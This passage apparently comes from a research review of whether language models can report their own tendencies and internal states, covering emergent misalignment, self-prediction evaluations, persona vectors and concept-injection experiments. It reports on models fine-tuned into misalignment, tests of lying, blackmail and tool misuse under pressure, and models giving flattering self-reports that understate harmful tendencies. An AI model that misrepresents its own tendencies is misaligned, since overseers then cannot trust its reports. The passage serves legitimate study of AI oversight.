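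The two studies of misalignment disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Weckauff and colleagues also used the self-assessment questions from the earlier study by Vaugrante and colleagues. The models that chose the aligned description scored between 0.28 and 0.41, up from 0.04 before fine-tuning. In the earlier study, the GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code averaged 0.36. Self-assessments in both studies therefore moved towards misalignment but stayed below the midpoint. Vaugrante and colleagues compared each model's answers with those it gave before fine-tuning and found a large change, whereas Weckauff and colleagues had these models choose between an aligned and a misaligned description, and they wrongly chose the aligned one.

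Betley and colleagues' model could describe its code as insecure, but this is a much narrower description than calling itself misaligned. A model could have learned the first fact about itself without the second.

Other evidence suggests that such fine-tuning can disrupt a model's picture of itself rather than replace it with a malicious one. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most gave scattered answers, many of which mentioned neither the model's real name nor its developer. Nearly all the models also dropped to about chance accuracy at distinguishing their own summaries from Claude's. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still identified itself correctly, but its answers became scattered when the researchers told it to respond in the form of a Python string. Asking the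 question only in its ordinary form would have missed this change.

### Tendencies that nobody installed

Operators mostly want to know about tendencies that no experimenter chose. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar tested whether models can describe these. Their nine evaluations covered demographic bias, exam accuracy, giving in to pushback, choosing answers that earn points over true ones, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, blackmail and similar acts, and two behaviors of an airline service agent. They tested six small or mid-sized models, as well as three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

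Each evaluation measures how often a model shows a behavior under several conditions. In the pushback test, the conditions are exam subjects, and the behavior is abandoning a correct answer when the user insists on another. The model predicts its rate for each condition, and its score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A high score requires predicting higher rates for the subjects in which the model gives in more often. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero, as Llama 3.3 70B did when it predicted that it would never give in.

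The researchers asked each model about itself. As the main controls, they also asked it about "capable AI agents in general" in the same situations, and tested how well the other models' answers about themselves predicted its behavior.

| What the models saw | About itself | About AI agents in general | Other models about themselves, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
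| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Seeing the test items helped a great deal, but asking the model about itself did not. With the items in view, the difference between the self and general questions was −0.03 (95 percent interval −0.10 to +0.03). Models also had no special advantage in using records of their own past behavior. When they saw their own measured rates on other conditions, they scored +0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records as an outside analyst, scored +0.28.

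The +0.35 overstates how much other models know, because averaging removes noise. If $n$ forecasts each correlate with the behavior at $r$ and with one another at $\rho$, their average correlates with the behavior at

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)/n}}.$$

If ten forecasts each correlated with a model's behavior at $r = 0.24$ and with one another at $\rho = 0.4$, their average would reach 0.35, even though none was individually better than the model's own forecast. A fairer comparison takes one model's answers at a time and correlates them with its own behavior and with each other model's behavior. With the items in view, the answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behavior and at +0.25 with other models' behavior. This gap would be larger if the answers reflected much self-specific knowledge.

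A null result means little if there is nothing particular to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of the reliable variation that is specific to one model as

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2,$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. For exam accuracy the share was about 0.04, since models find the same subjects hard. For an airline agent's violations of company policy it was about 0.97. Self-predictions did poorly there too, but that test had only seven conditions, and the models saw only the start of what would be a long conversation.

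The models may have some knowledge of themselves. After the researchers controlled for the other models' average behavior, self-predictions made with the items in view still correlated with behavior at +0.12 (interval +0.05 to +0.20). This small correlation could also come from a model reading the items differently from the other models.

### Larger models and flattering answers

Frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than those of smaller models. On the four evaluations suited to this comparison, the difference was +0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so the data fit a modest improvement as well as none. Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to give better self-reports, but the correlation of +0.48 isn't statistically significant in so small a group.

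Some frontier models predicted their own behavior better when they could reason and see the items, but their predictions about AI agents in general also improved. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that stronger models have a better theory of how AI assistants behave, which the models could have learned from text about assistants.

On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, models gave lower rates when asked about themselves in the second person than when asked about AI agents in general. The difference was about 15 percentage points when they saw only a description of the evaluation and 9 points when they saw the items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is flattering, models rated themselves higher than the general agent. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than the comparisons they had planned in advance.

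The wording of the question seems to matter because models can take "would you" as a request to state a policy. Models often predicted a rate of exactly zero for themselves but gave a graded estimate for agents in general. This tendency was stronger when the prompt named the behavior plainly. One Gemini model predicted that it would choose the answer worth more points 75 percent of the time, but its prediction fell to 0 percent once the prompt explained that this meant picking a wrong answer for points.

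To test whether the models were withholding accurate answers about their behavior, the researchers asked only how many behaviors on a list a model would engage in, so that it did not have to identify any particular one. The results were no better than chance. Rewriting the question in slang helped only one model on one evaluation.

### A moving target

Developers could try to train a model to describe itself accurately by measuring its behavior, then fine-tuning it to state the measured rates. But the same weights produce both the behavior and the description, so the training can change the behavior it is teaching the model to describe.

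In an invented example, a model gives in to pushback 40 percent of the time. Its developers train it to say "40 percent", but the training also makes it firmer, and it now gives in only 30 percent of the time. They measure again, return to the original model and train it on the new figure. Suppose that training on a record of $r$ percent always leaves a model that gives in $10 + r/2$ percent of the time:

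| Round | Record used for training, and what the model then says | What the model then does | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| 2 | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| 3 | 25% | 22.5% | 2.5 points |

After each round, the model's answer matches its training record perfectly, so a test against that record would never show an error. The answer matches the model's current behavior imperfectly. In this example the answer and the behavior converge on 20 percent, but they would never converge if each round changed the behavior by more than the last.

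Blandfort and Pawar ran one round of such training on four models. The behavior was a form of agreeableness, measured as how much more often a model affirmed a trait when "yes" was the affirming answer than when "no" was. All four models became much better at predicting it on new categories of question. Llama 3.3 70B's behavior changed most, by 0.27 on average, and its predictions after training partly described how it had behaved before. Gemma 4 31B changed by only 0.05, so its description was nearly up to date after one round.

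Training can also make a model's behavior easier to predict without its self-reports. On the demographic-bias evaluation, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.22, but the average behavior of other models also became a better predictor of Llama's behavior, by 0.13. More than half of the apparent gain in self-knowledge therefore came from Llama behaving more like other models. Most of Gemma's gain of 0.41 remained after correcting for this effect. No model improved consistently across evaluations.

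Learning to predict single replies also didn't help models describe their tendencies. The researchers trained models with Binder and colleagues' method, and Llama's accuracy on properties of its next reply rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, while the score for its self-reports about tendencies rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. They suggest that a network computes a single reply as it processes the prompt, so training only has to connect that information to the answer. No single computation represents a rate across many situations, so a model may have to memorize that rate as a separate fact. The researchers haven't tested this explanation on the models' activations.

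### Why installed tendencies are easier

The fine-tuning experiments and *Strangers to Themselves* set very different tasks. In the fine-tuning experiments, a model trained on thousands of risky choices has to report the one strong, recent tendency it learned from them. *Strangers to Themselves* requires a model to rank dozens of situations by how often it behaves in a certain way, when the differences may be small and training never targeted them.

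The two tests also score answers differently. A model that always takes the risky option, and says so whatever the situation, would get full marks on Bozoukov and colleagues' test, but the same constant answer would score zero in *Strangers to Themselves*, however accurate it was. A model can therefore pass the first test and fail the second, and neither result predicts the other.

*The Quine Test* (2026) supports the weak result for natural tendencies with a different method. Ten models wrote self-descriptions of 100 to 2,000 words, and other models read these before making 110 choices between pairs of options. On average, reading a description didn't bring the readers' choices closer to those of the model that wrote it. Reading its own description even changed the describing model's choices. A fresh copy of that model that had read nothing matched its preferences better than another model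 that had read the description.

By contrast, Tagade and colleagues found that training on self-reports from a misaligned GPT-4.1 could make another copy of the model misaligned. Training on a description is a much stronger intervention than reading one, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. But we would expect their results to differ in this way if a strong installed tendency affects a model's self-description more than its ordinary preferences do.

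The random preferences fall between these extremes, since researchers installed them but the model had to report many separate values. Models succeeded at this task, although only the largest of the Qwen3 models did. A useful next experiment would install progressively weaker tendencies to find the point at which self-reports no longer match them.

### When the traits themselves form

If fine-tuning makes a tendency easy to report by pushing the model toward an existing concept, that concept must have formed before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for four such concepts (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor) in 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B.

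Base models don't reliably follow instructions about how to behave, so the researchers described a character called Alex, who might be cruel or kind, and let the model continue the text. They kept only coherent continuations that expressed the intended trait or its opposite, and subtracted the average activations:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{opposite}}.$$

They then added a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model answered neutral prompts, and a judge model scored how much the trait increased.

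Usable vectors existed within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, and perhaps earlier, since the method fails until the model can write coherent text. The evil vector reached nearly its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous one was still barely effective at the end of pretraining. The directions also kept changing. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 would mean the same direction), but they could still steer the finished assistant. A second model, Apertus 8B, gave broadly similar results from its earliest available checkpoint, 1.4 percent of the way through pretraining.

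These vectors show when a model has learned the concept of a trait, but not whether it knows that it has the trait. A base model that can portray Alex as cruel can also portray another character as kind, and neither portrayal describes how the model itself tends to behave. Because the vectors appear early, it is plausible that fine-tuning could give a model a tendency it can report long before pretraining ends, but testing this would require fine-tuning early checkpoints and asking them about their tendencies.

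Post-training then changes how strongly each trait can appear. In OLMo 3, the impolite vector weakened after SFT, while the evil and sycophantic vectors weakened only after DPO. Reinforcement learning weakened them slightly further. A self-description learned from SFT examples could therefore be out of date by the end of post-training, as it can be after a model trains on its own record.

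## Reporting changes to its own activations

Adding a trait vector to a model's activations changes what the model writes. Researchers can use the same intervention to test the model's self-knowledge, by altering its activations and asking it about the change. They leave the text unchanged, so the prompt alone doesn't reveal the right answer.

### Whether, where and what

Most of these experiments add a vector $v$ to the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads from and adds to. At a chosen layer, the activations at token $t$ become

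$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. Strengths aren't comparable between studies, because some researchers multiply a vector of natural length and others set its length relative to the model's typical activations.

| Task | Example question | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Location | "Which of these nine sentences did we alter?" | One in nine |
| Detection | "Did we alter anything?" | Depends on how readily the model says yes |
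| Identification | "Which concept did we add?" | Close to zero |

A model can locate a change by comparing the sentences and picking the odd one out. To detect a change with nothing to compare it to, the model needs some standard of normal processing. Identifying the change may require no awareness of it, since adding a vector for "bread" to the model's activations makes it more likely to say "bread" whether or not it has noticed anything.

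### Concept injection in Claude models

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models could both detect and identify changes to their activations. To make a vector for a word, he recorded a model's activations on "Tell me about" followed by that word, then subtracted the average activations for other words. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network, injected the vector in some trials, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about.

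A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent reply, said yes, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes trials in which the model writes about a concept, such as bread, for no apparent reason and then infers from its own text that something is wrong.

Claude Opus 4.1, the newest of the nine models, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. Without an injection, none of the nine released models reported a thought in 100 trials. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", Opus denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Stronger injections often dominated the reply or made it incoherent.

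The vector might simply push a model to talk about bread, which it could easily do by claiming to detect a thought about bread. To test this, Lindsey told Opus 4.1 to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. This let the model mention bread without claiming to detect anything, but it still succeeded in 18 percent of 50 trials.

Post-training strongly affected the results. Base models often reported injected thoughts when there were none, and no base model detected real injections more often than it raised false alarms. Anthropic had also trained "helpful-only" variants from the same base models to minimize refusals. Some of these raised many false alarms, but the variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 detected injections significantly more often than they raised false alarms. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best overall, but among the other models, success wasn't closely related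 to general capability.

### Learning to locate a change during pretraining

These comparisons can't show when an ability first appears. To find out, two teams have tested location on OLMo's pretraining checkpoints.

Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed a model's activations on one of two sentences. They used either dropout, which sets random activations to zero and scales up the rest, or Gaussian noise, which adds random numbers to the activations. Neither carries any meaning that could push the model towards a particular word. They tested eight finished models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. At suitable strengths, all eight could locate the disturbed sentence at least about 80 percent of the time, and most reached 100 percent.

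The researchers also tested ten pretraining checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Its accuracy stayed near chance for most of pretraining and rose only in the final checkpoints. Well before then, it could say which of two undisturbed sentences was about animals, so it had already learned to answer questions with two options. But the researchers chose the strengths of the disturbances to suit the finished model. Earlier checkpoints may be more fragile, and different strengths might have revealed the ability sooner.

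A model that performs at chance may have no usable trace of the disturbance left by the time it answers, or it may have one and not use it. Dustin Rubin and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They gave the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model nine short sentences, added a vector to the activations for one of them, and asked the model which sentence had been altered. They also trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the activations at the point where the model would answer.

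| OLMo 3 32B, vector four times the typical activation size | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens, altered at layer 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model, altered at layer 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model, altered at layer 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

After 8.4 billion tokens, about 0.15 percent of the first pretraining stage, the probe was nearly perfect and the model was exactly at chance. Most of this gap had closed in the released base model, which had no post-training. That model had also gone through mid-training and training on long documents, so ordinary pretraining may not account for all of the change.

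The trace doesn't depend on pretraining, since the probe found the altered sentence 37.2 percent of the time in the untrained network, compared with 11.3 percent for a control probe trained on shuffled labels. In another experiment, Rubin and colleagues used networks with random weights and removed the instructions and the question. With a vector eight times the typical activation size, a probe placed just after the sentences scored 31.5 percent, and one placed 256 tokens later still scored 21.5 percent. Attention carries the change forward even when its weights are random. When the researchers blocked all attention from the altered sentence to later tokens, the change at those tokens vanished.

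Pretraining therefore strengthens a trace that the architecture already produces, and much later the model's answers start to agree with it. The gap between the probes and the model's answers is partly because each probe learned from 288 labeled examples and the model had none. To show that the model uses this trace to answer, researchers would have to alter the trace and see whether the answers change.

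The results also depend heavily on the injection layer. In the released base model, injecting the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0 cut accuracy from 89.6 to 37.7 percent. A team that tested only layer 6 would have concluded that the model is poor at this task. Rubin and colleagues chose layer 0 after seeing the results, so 89.6 percent is close to a best case.

### Detecting an injected concept after DPO

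A base model that can locate a change may be unable to report whether one occurred. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Uzay Macar and colleagues, repeats Lindsey's experiment on OLMo 3.1 32B after each training stage. The base and SFT models often reported thoughts in trials without an injection, and injections didn't make these reports more likely. False alarms fell to about zero only after DPO, while some true detections remained.

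To find out which part of DPO was responsible, Macar and colleagues trained the SFT model further in several ways on the same 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They also applied DPO directly to the base model. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points, and the share of injections that the model both detected and named.

| Model | Detections minus false alarms | Detected and named |
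|---|---|---|
| Official SFT model | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| Official DPO model | +9.8 | 3.5% |
| SFT model, then DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| SFT model, then DPO without a reference model | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| SFT model, then another loss comparing the two answers | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| Base model, then DPO | +8.4 | 2.4% |
| SFT model, then DPO with randomly assigned preferences | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| SFT model, then DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 | 1.0% |
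| SFT model, then SFT on preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | −15.6 | 4.8% |
| SFT model, then SFT on rejected answers | −16.2 | 4.6% |

Training on good answers alone didn't help. The model had to learn from the contrast between better and worse answers, with the better ones marked as preferred. The subject mattered much less. Preference pairs from any one of eight areas, such as math, code or safety, gave a positive score, and the score stayed positive when any one area was removed. The score also depended on how closely DPO kept the model to its starting point. It was about zero when $\beta$, the constant that controls this, was set to 0.5 instead of 0.1.

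The negative scores may come from how the replies were graded, rather than from injections making models deny being injected. A judge model counted incoherent replies as failures to detect the injection. Injections can make replies incoherent, so a model that said yes at random could score below zero.

The last column suggests that DPO's clearest effect is on false alarms. The models with extra SFT detected and named 4.6 to 4.8 percent of the injected concepts, more than the official DPO model. Some of these successes may not reflect real detection, because the injected vector can supply the right word to a model that says yes whether or not a concept was injected. Still, DPO may have taught the model not to claim a detection without evidence, rather than to detect injections.

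### Noise gives a different picture of DPO

Fornasiere and colleagues also tested detection after each training stage. They gave the model a single sentence, disturbed it in some trials and asked whether they had disturbed it. The base model answered yes about half the time with or without a disturbance, although it could almost always identify the disturbed sentence when given two to compare. After SFT, it answered yes more often as the disturbance grew stronger. DPO made yes answers rarer at every strength, and reinforcement learning made them slightly rarer still.

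DPO had the same effect on questions that the model had no way to answer, such as whether a coin tossed before the conversation had landed on heads. When the right answer was clearly yes, the model still said yes. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore concluded that DPO had raised the model's criterion for saying yes without lowering its sensitivity.

This conclusion is more secure for noise than for dropout. The researchers tested the model at each stage over a different range of strengths, starting just below the point where it could locate the disturbed sentence. The noise ranges were almost the same after SFT and DPO, but the dropout range began at a rate of 0.06 after SFT and 0.26 after DPO, so the model seems to have been less sensitive to weak dropout after DPO.

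| | Concept injection | Noise and dropout |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A vector with a meaning, added at one layer | Random changes without a meaning, at every layer |
| How the model answers | In its own words, graded by another model | With one of two letters, read from the next token |
| After SFT | Detections don't exceed false alarms | Stronger disturbances bring more yes answers |
| After DPO | Detections exceed false alarms | Fewer yes answers, with or without a disturbance |

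Both studies found that DPO makes OLMo less likely to say yes. They disagree about whether the model could detect changes to its activations before DPO, and any of the differences in the table could explain this. Most likely, the model can detect some changes after SFT, and this is measurable when it chooses between two letters, but false alarms and incoherent replies make it hard to see in free text.

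DPO could still improve sensitivity to concept vectors in particular. In Gemma 3 27B, Macar and colleagues found late-layer features, which they call gates, that push the model towards "no" by default. An injected vector activates other features that suppress the gates, so the model can answer "yes". When the researchers returned the most important gates to their normal activity during injections, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. The leading gate responded much more weakly to injections in the base model. However, such gates might also be how the network implements a stricter criterion for answering "yes", so this evidence fits both accounts. Testing OLMo on both kinds of change after each stage, with the same two-letter answers, would help decide between the two accounts, but neither team did this.

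### Signals that models suppress

If post-training teaches a model to deny having thoughts, it may also hide real detections. Macar and colleagues tested this by removing the model's refusal direction, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. At each layer they subtracted the part of the activations $h$ that lies along this direction $r$:

$$h' = h - w\,\frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\,r,$$

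where $w$ sets how much to remove. In Gemma 3 27B, at an injection strength of 2, this raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent. The model both detected and named 24.1 percent of the concepts, up from 4.6 percent.

The effect is much smaller in OLMo. With a simpler version of the method, the average gain at strength 2 was 33 percentage points in Gemma and negligible in OLMo, although OLMo gained up to 15 points at its best setting. Removing a random direction of the same size generally didn't help. OLMo also gained the least of the five models trained with DPO to affirm having internal states. These results fit the noise experiments, in which OLMo became more reluctant to say yes to uncertain questions in general, not only those about itself.

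Something besides reluctance also limited Gemma's reports. The researchers trained a single vector, added to one layer in every trial, on examples of correct reports. On 100 concepts outside the training set, it raised detection by 75 percentage points with no false alarms. Detection still depended on the injection layer in much the same way, so they conclude that the vector mainly strengthened an ability the model already had. However, the gates mattered less with the vector added, and features in late layers mattered more.

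Larger models may suppress detections too. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. For trials where the model denied an injection, they used each layer's activations to estimate the odds of it answering "yes" rather than "no". In the middle layers, these odds were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection, but the late layers reversed this. When the researchers asked unrelated questions whose answer was obviously no, injections lowered the odds of "yes".

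### Model size and direct training

Larger models seem better at locating an injected concept, at least among small models. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, asked Llama models which of five sentences had a concept injected. At the best layer and injection strength, the 1-billion-parameter model was no better than the 20 percent expected by chance, while the 3-billion model reached about 65 percent and the 8-billion model about 88 percent. Gemma 4 models with 2, 4 and 26 billion parameters all did better than chance, though accuracy didn't rise with every increase in size.

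Hahami and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama models to identify which of ten sentences had been altered. They did not train the models on a second task, which was to say which of two sentences had the stronger injection. The table shows results for models trained on concept vectors at random layers, averaged over all the layers and strengths tested.

| Model | Location before | Location after | Comparing strength before | Comparing strength after |
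|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| Chance | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

Even the smallest model could learn to locate a change, so its earlier failure didn't come from a lack of information in the network. Its gain may look larger than the others' partly because of which layers the researchers used in training. They list layers 0 to 15, which cover the whole depth of the smallest model but only half that of the 8-billion-parameter model, yet they tested all three models at every depth.

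They also report that the training carries over to comparing the strength of injections, citing a rise from 30.2 to 52.2 percent in another version of the smallest model. But 52.2 percent is about chance, since every pair of sentences appeared with the stronger injection in each position and a model that ignored the injections would score 50 percent. Before training, the model either tended to pick the weaker injection or gave unusable answers at some strengths. The rise from 49.9 to 100 percent at its best setting is better evidence.

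The exact figures for the effect of model size need some caution. In the fine-tuning results, the 3-billion-parameter model scores 100 percent with ten sentences at its best setting before any fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with 65 percent on the easier task with five sentences.

Detection varies less regularly with model size. Qwen3-235B's detections held up better than Gemma 3 27B's when Macar and colleagues required a rigid answer format, but the two models differ in much more than size. In tests by Singh and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection, while the smaller Qwen3-32B did so fairly often with few false alarms.

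### A bias towards yes

To check whether injections make a model more likely to say yes to anything, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. The number of yes answers didn't rise.

But counting "yes" answers can miss a bias toward "yes" if the model strongly favors "no" to begin with. Suppose an injection raises a model's raw score for "yes" by 4 relative to its score for "no", whatever the question. If the "yes" score starts 3 below the "no" score for "Do you detect an injected thought?", the probability of "yes" rises from 5 to 73 percent. If it starts 10 below for a question whose answer is obviously no, the probability stays below 1 percent.

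Hahami and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the scores themselves. In Llama 3.1 8B, they compared the question about injected thoughts with control questions, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Injection shifted the scores for both by almost the same amount, with a correlation of 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength. The model's extra yes answers therefore gave no evidence of detection. An appendix to the same paper treats this correlation as a sign of genuine sensitivity, but a matching shift on control questions can't support that.

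Lederman and Mahowald used control questions that resembled the real question of whether a thought had been injected into Qwen. They asked Qwen whether the researcher had injected a thought into another model, or had given Qwen the feeling of having hands. At many layers, Qwen answered yes about another model as often as about itself. At one of the better settings, it answered yes to the question about hands 29 percent of the time. At the best layers, it still answered yes most often about its own injected thoughts, so it could detect some of them even after allowing for its bias toward answering yes, but much less often than the raw rate suggests.

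Macar and colleagues instead tested whether the vectors work only by pushing the model along one "yes" direction. They took the difference between the vectors for pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected. In 23.3 percent of pairs, both this difference and its exact opposite triggered detection. Opposite vectors can't both push the model in the same direction, so a bias toward "yes" could contribute to detection but can't be the only cause.

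Location tests largely avoid this objection. A general push towards "yes" doesn't favor sentence 4 over sentence 7, and researchers can cancel any preference for a position by disturbing each sentence in turn. A disturbance could still make the model choose the disturbed sentence whatever the question. Fornasiere and colleagues ruled this out by disturbing one sentence and asking which sentence was about animals. At the disturbance strengths they used, the models answered correctly at least 95 percent of the time, even when the disturbed sentence was the wrong answer.

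### Noticing that something is odd

A model may detect that its processing is unusual but nothing more specific. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, 75 percent of Qwen3-235B's 4,733 wrong guesses about the injected concept were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21 percent. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it, but the guesses were mostly common, concrete words.

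Other results also separate noticing an injection from naming the injected concept. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, Qwen reported injections about as often, but it named the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. Its wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. The vector seems to take time to pull the model towards the right word. Macar and colleagues likewise found that detection and identification in Gemma rely on mostly different layers.

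Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell that a change comes from inside the network. In some trials, they left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injected thought. Those answers aren't clearly mistakes, because the only other option was that nothing had happened. When they added a third option for manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and usually chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed the three-way test.

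The models' reports therefore seem to track irregularity in general. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rule out introspection, since a model could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. In an experiment by Lindsey, Claude models could repeat a sentence word for word and also name an unrelated concept injected while they read it. This shows that they can distinguish the text from the injection when the two differ, but not that they could do so when the text itself pushes them towards the concept.

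Two of the eight models tested, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, can apparently distinguish kinds of irregularity. Without any examples, both became better at telling dropout from Gaussian noise as either disturbance grew stronger. When Fornasiere and colleagues called dropout "masking" and the noise "jitter", Qwen3-32B correctly identified up to 86.7 percent of the noise. Fifty pairs of control labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", didn't produce the same pattern. Detecting only that something is wrong couldn't produce this result.

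Models may also answer from cues in the input. Singh and colleagues confirmed this for a different kind of test, in which a model learns from examples to predict labels calculated from its own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words did as well as the model, and when the researchers made the labels independent of the text's meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label. Input cues don't explain success at reporting altered activations, because the words are the same wherever the change is made. In most of the models that Fornasiere and colleagues tested, the disturbance made the second sentence look more probable, so the models weren't simply choosing the sentence that then looked less probable.

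### States that nobody altered

Injected vectors are often large and out of place, while the states that users ask about arise from the conversation. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied reports of such states in eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, then followed each model through 100 ten-turn conversations. After every turn, they asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation to rate its state, for example how happy it was on a scale from 0 to 9.

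The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. Where a rating had a significant positive association with its probe, the probe explained on average 2.0 percent of the variation in ratings when the researchers read it from the model's previous response, and 13.6 percent when they read it after the question, just as the model began to answer. Asking the question moved the probe's score by about three standard deviations, and asking about the length of the previous response moved it just as far.

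The models use these activations to some extent. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations in each probe's direction, the ratings usually changed as expected. But a rating followed its own probe more closely than the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. The largest models' ratings were no more strongly connected to the state before the question than the smallest models' ratings were. Over part of the same range of sizes, though, models get much better at locating an injected vector.

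## Whether self-knowledge appears gradually or suddenly

Some kinds of self-knowledge improve steadily with training, others stay flat, and a few seem to arrive in a jump. A jump on a graph can reflect a real change in the model, but it can also come from the way researchers score answers or from the distance between the checkpoints they test. A change counts as sudden if it meets three conditions:

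- It happens within one or two gaps in a closely spaced series of checkpoints, with little change before or after.
- It appears in a continuous score, such as the probability of the right answer, as well as in the share of right answers.
- It recurs when researchers repeat the training with a different seed, the number that sets the random starting weights.

No result described so far meets all three, mainly because hardly anyone has repeated the training.

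Checkpoint spacing varies widely between studies. For most of training, neighboring Pythia checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart, or 0.7 percent of the run. Fornasiere and colleagues used ten OLMo checkpoints, spanning about 5.5 trillion tokens, to test whether a model can locate a disturbed sentence. The average gap between those checkpoints is about 600 billion tokens, twice Pythia's entire run, so an apparent jump between two of them could be a gradual rise. The choice of axis also affects how sudden a change looks. The last 1.5 trillion tokens of the OLMo span take up 27 percent of a graph with an ordinary axis but only about 5 percent of one with a logarithmic axis that starts at 8.4 billion tokens, which makes any late rise look abrupt.

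### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On one arithmetic benchmark, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters.

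"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists a kind of self-knowledge, "Calibration via P(True)", as emerging at 52 billion parameters, based on results from Kadavath and colleagues. In those results, P(True) was a better measure of confidence than comparing the probabilities of the answer options only in the largest model. Calibration on multiple-choice questions improved across all four model sizes, and the last step, from 12 to 52 billion parameters, was more than a fourfold increase.

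Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come from the scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets a whole answer of $L$ tokens right with probability

$$p^L.$$

More than 92 percent of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench tasks appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match or picking the right option. When researchers instead counted wrong tokens in GPT models' arithmetic, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they added test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

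The diary experiment of Prato and colleagues used this kind of score, since an answer counted only if it contained every entry. Suppose a diarist has eight entries and the model recalls each one independently with the same probability:

| Chance of recalling each entry | Chance of recalling all eight |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.4% |
| 0.80 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 92% |

Raising the share of entries recalled from 0.50 to 0.80 adds only about 16 percentage points to the exact score, while the smaller increase from 0.80 to 0.99 adds 75. In a test with 50 such diarists, the model at 0.50 would probably have no successes, although it recalls half of the entries. To check whether the diary experiment's size thresholds are real, researchers could score how far the number of recalled entries was from the right number.

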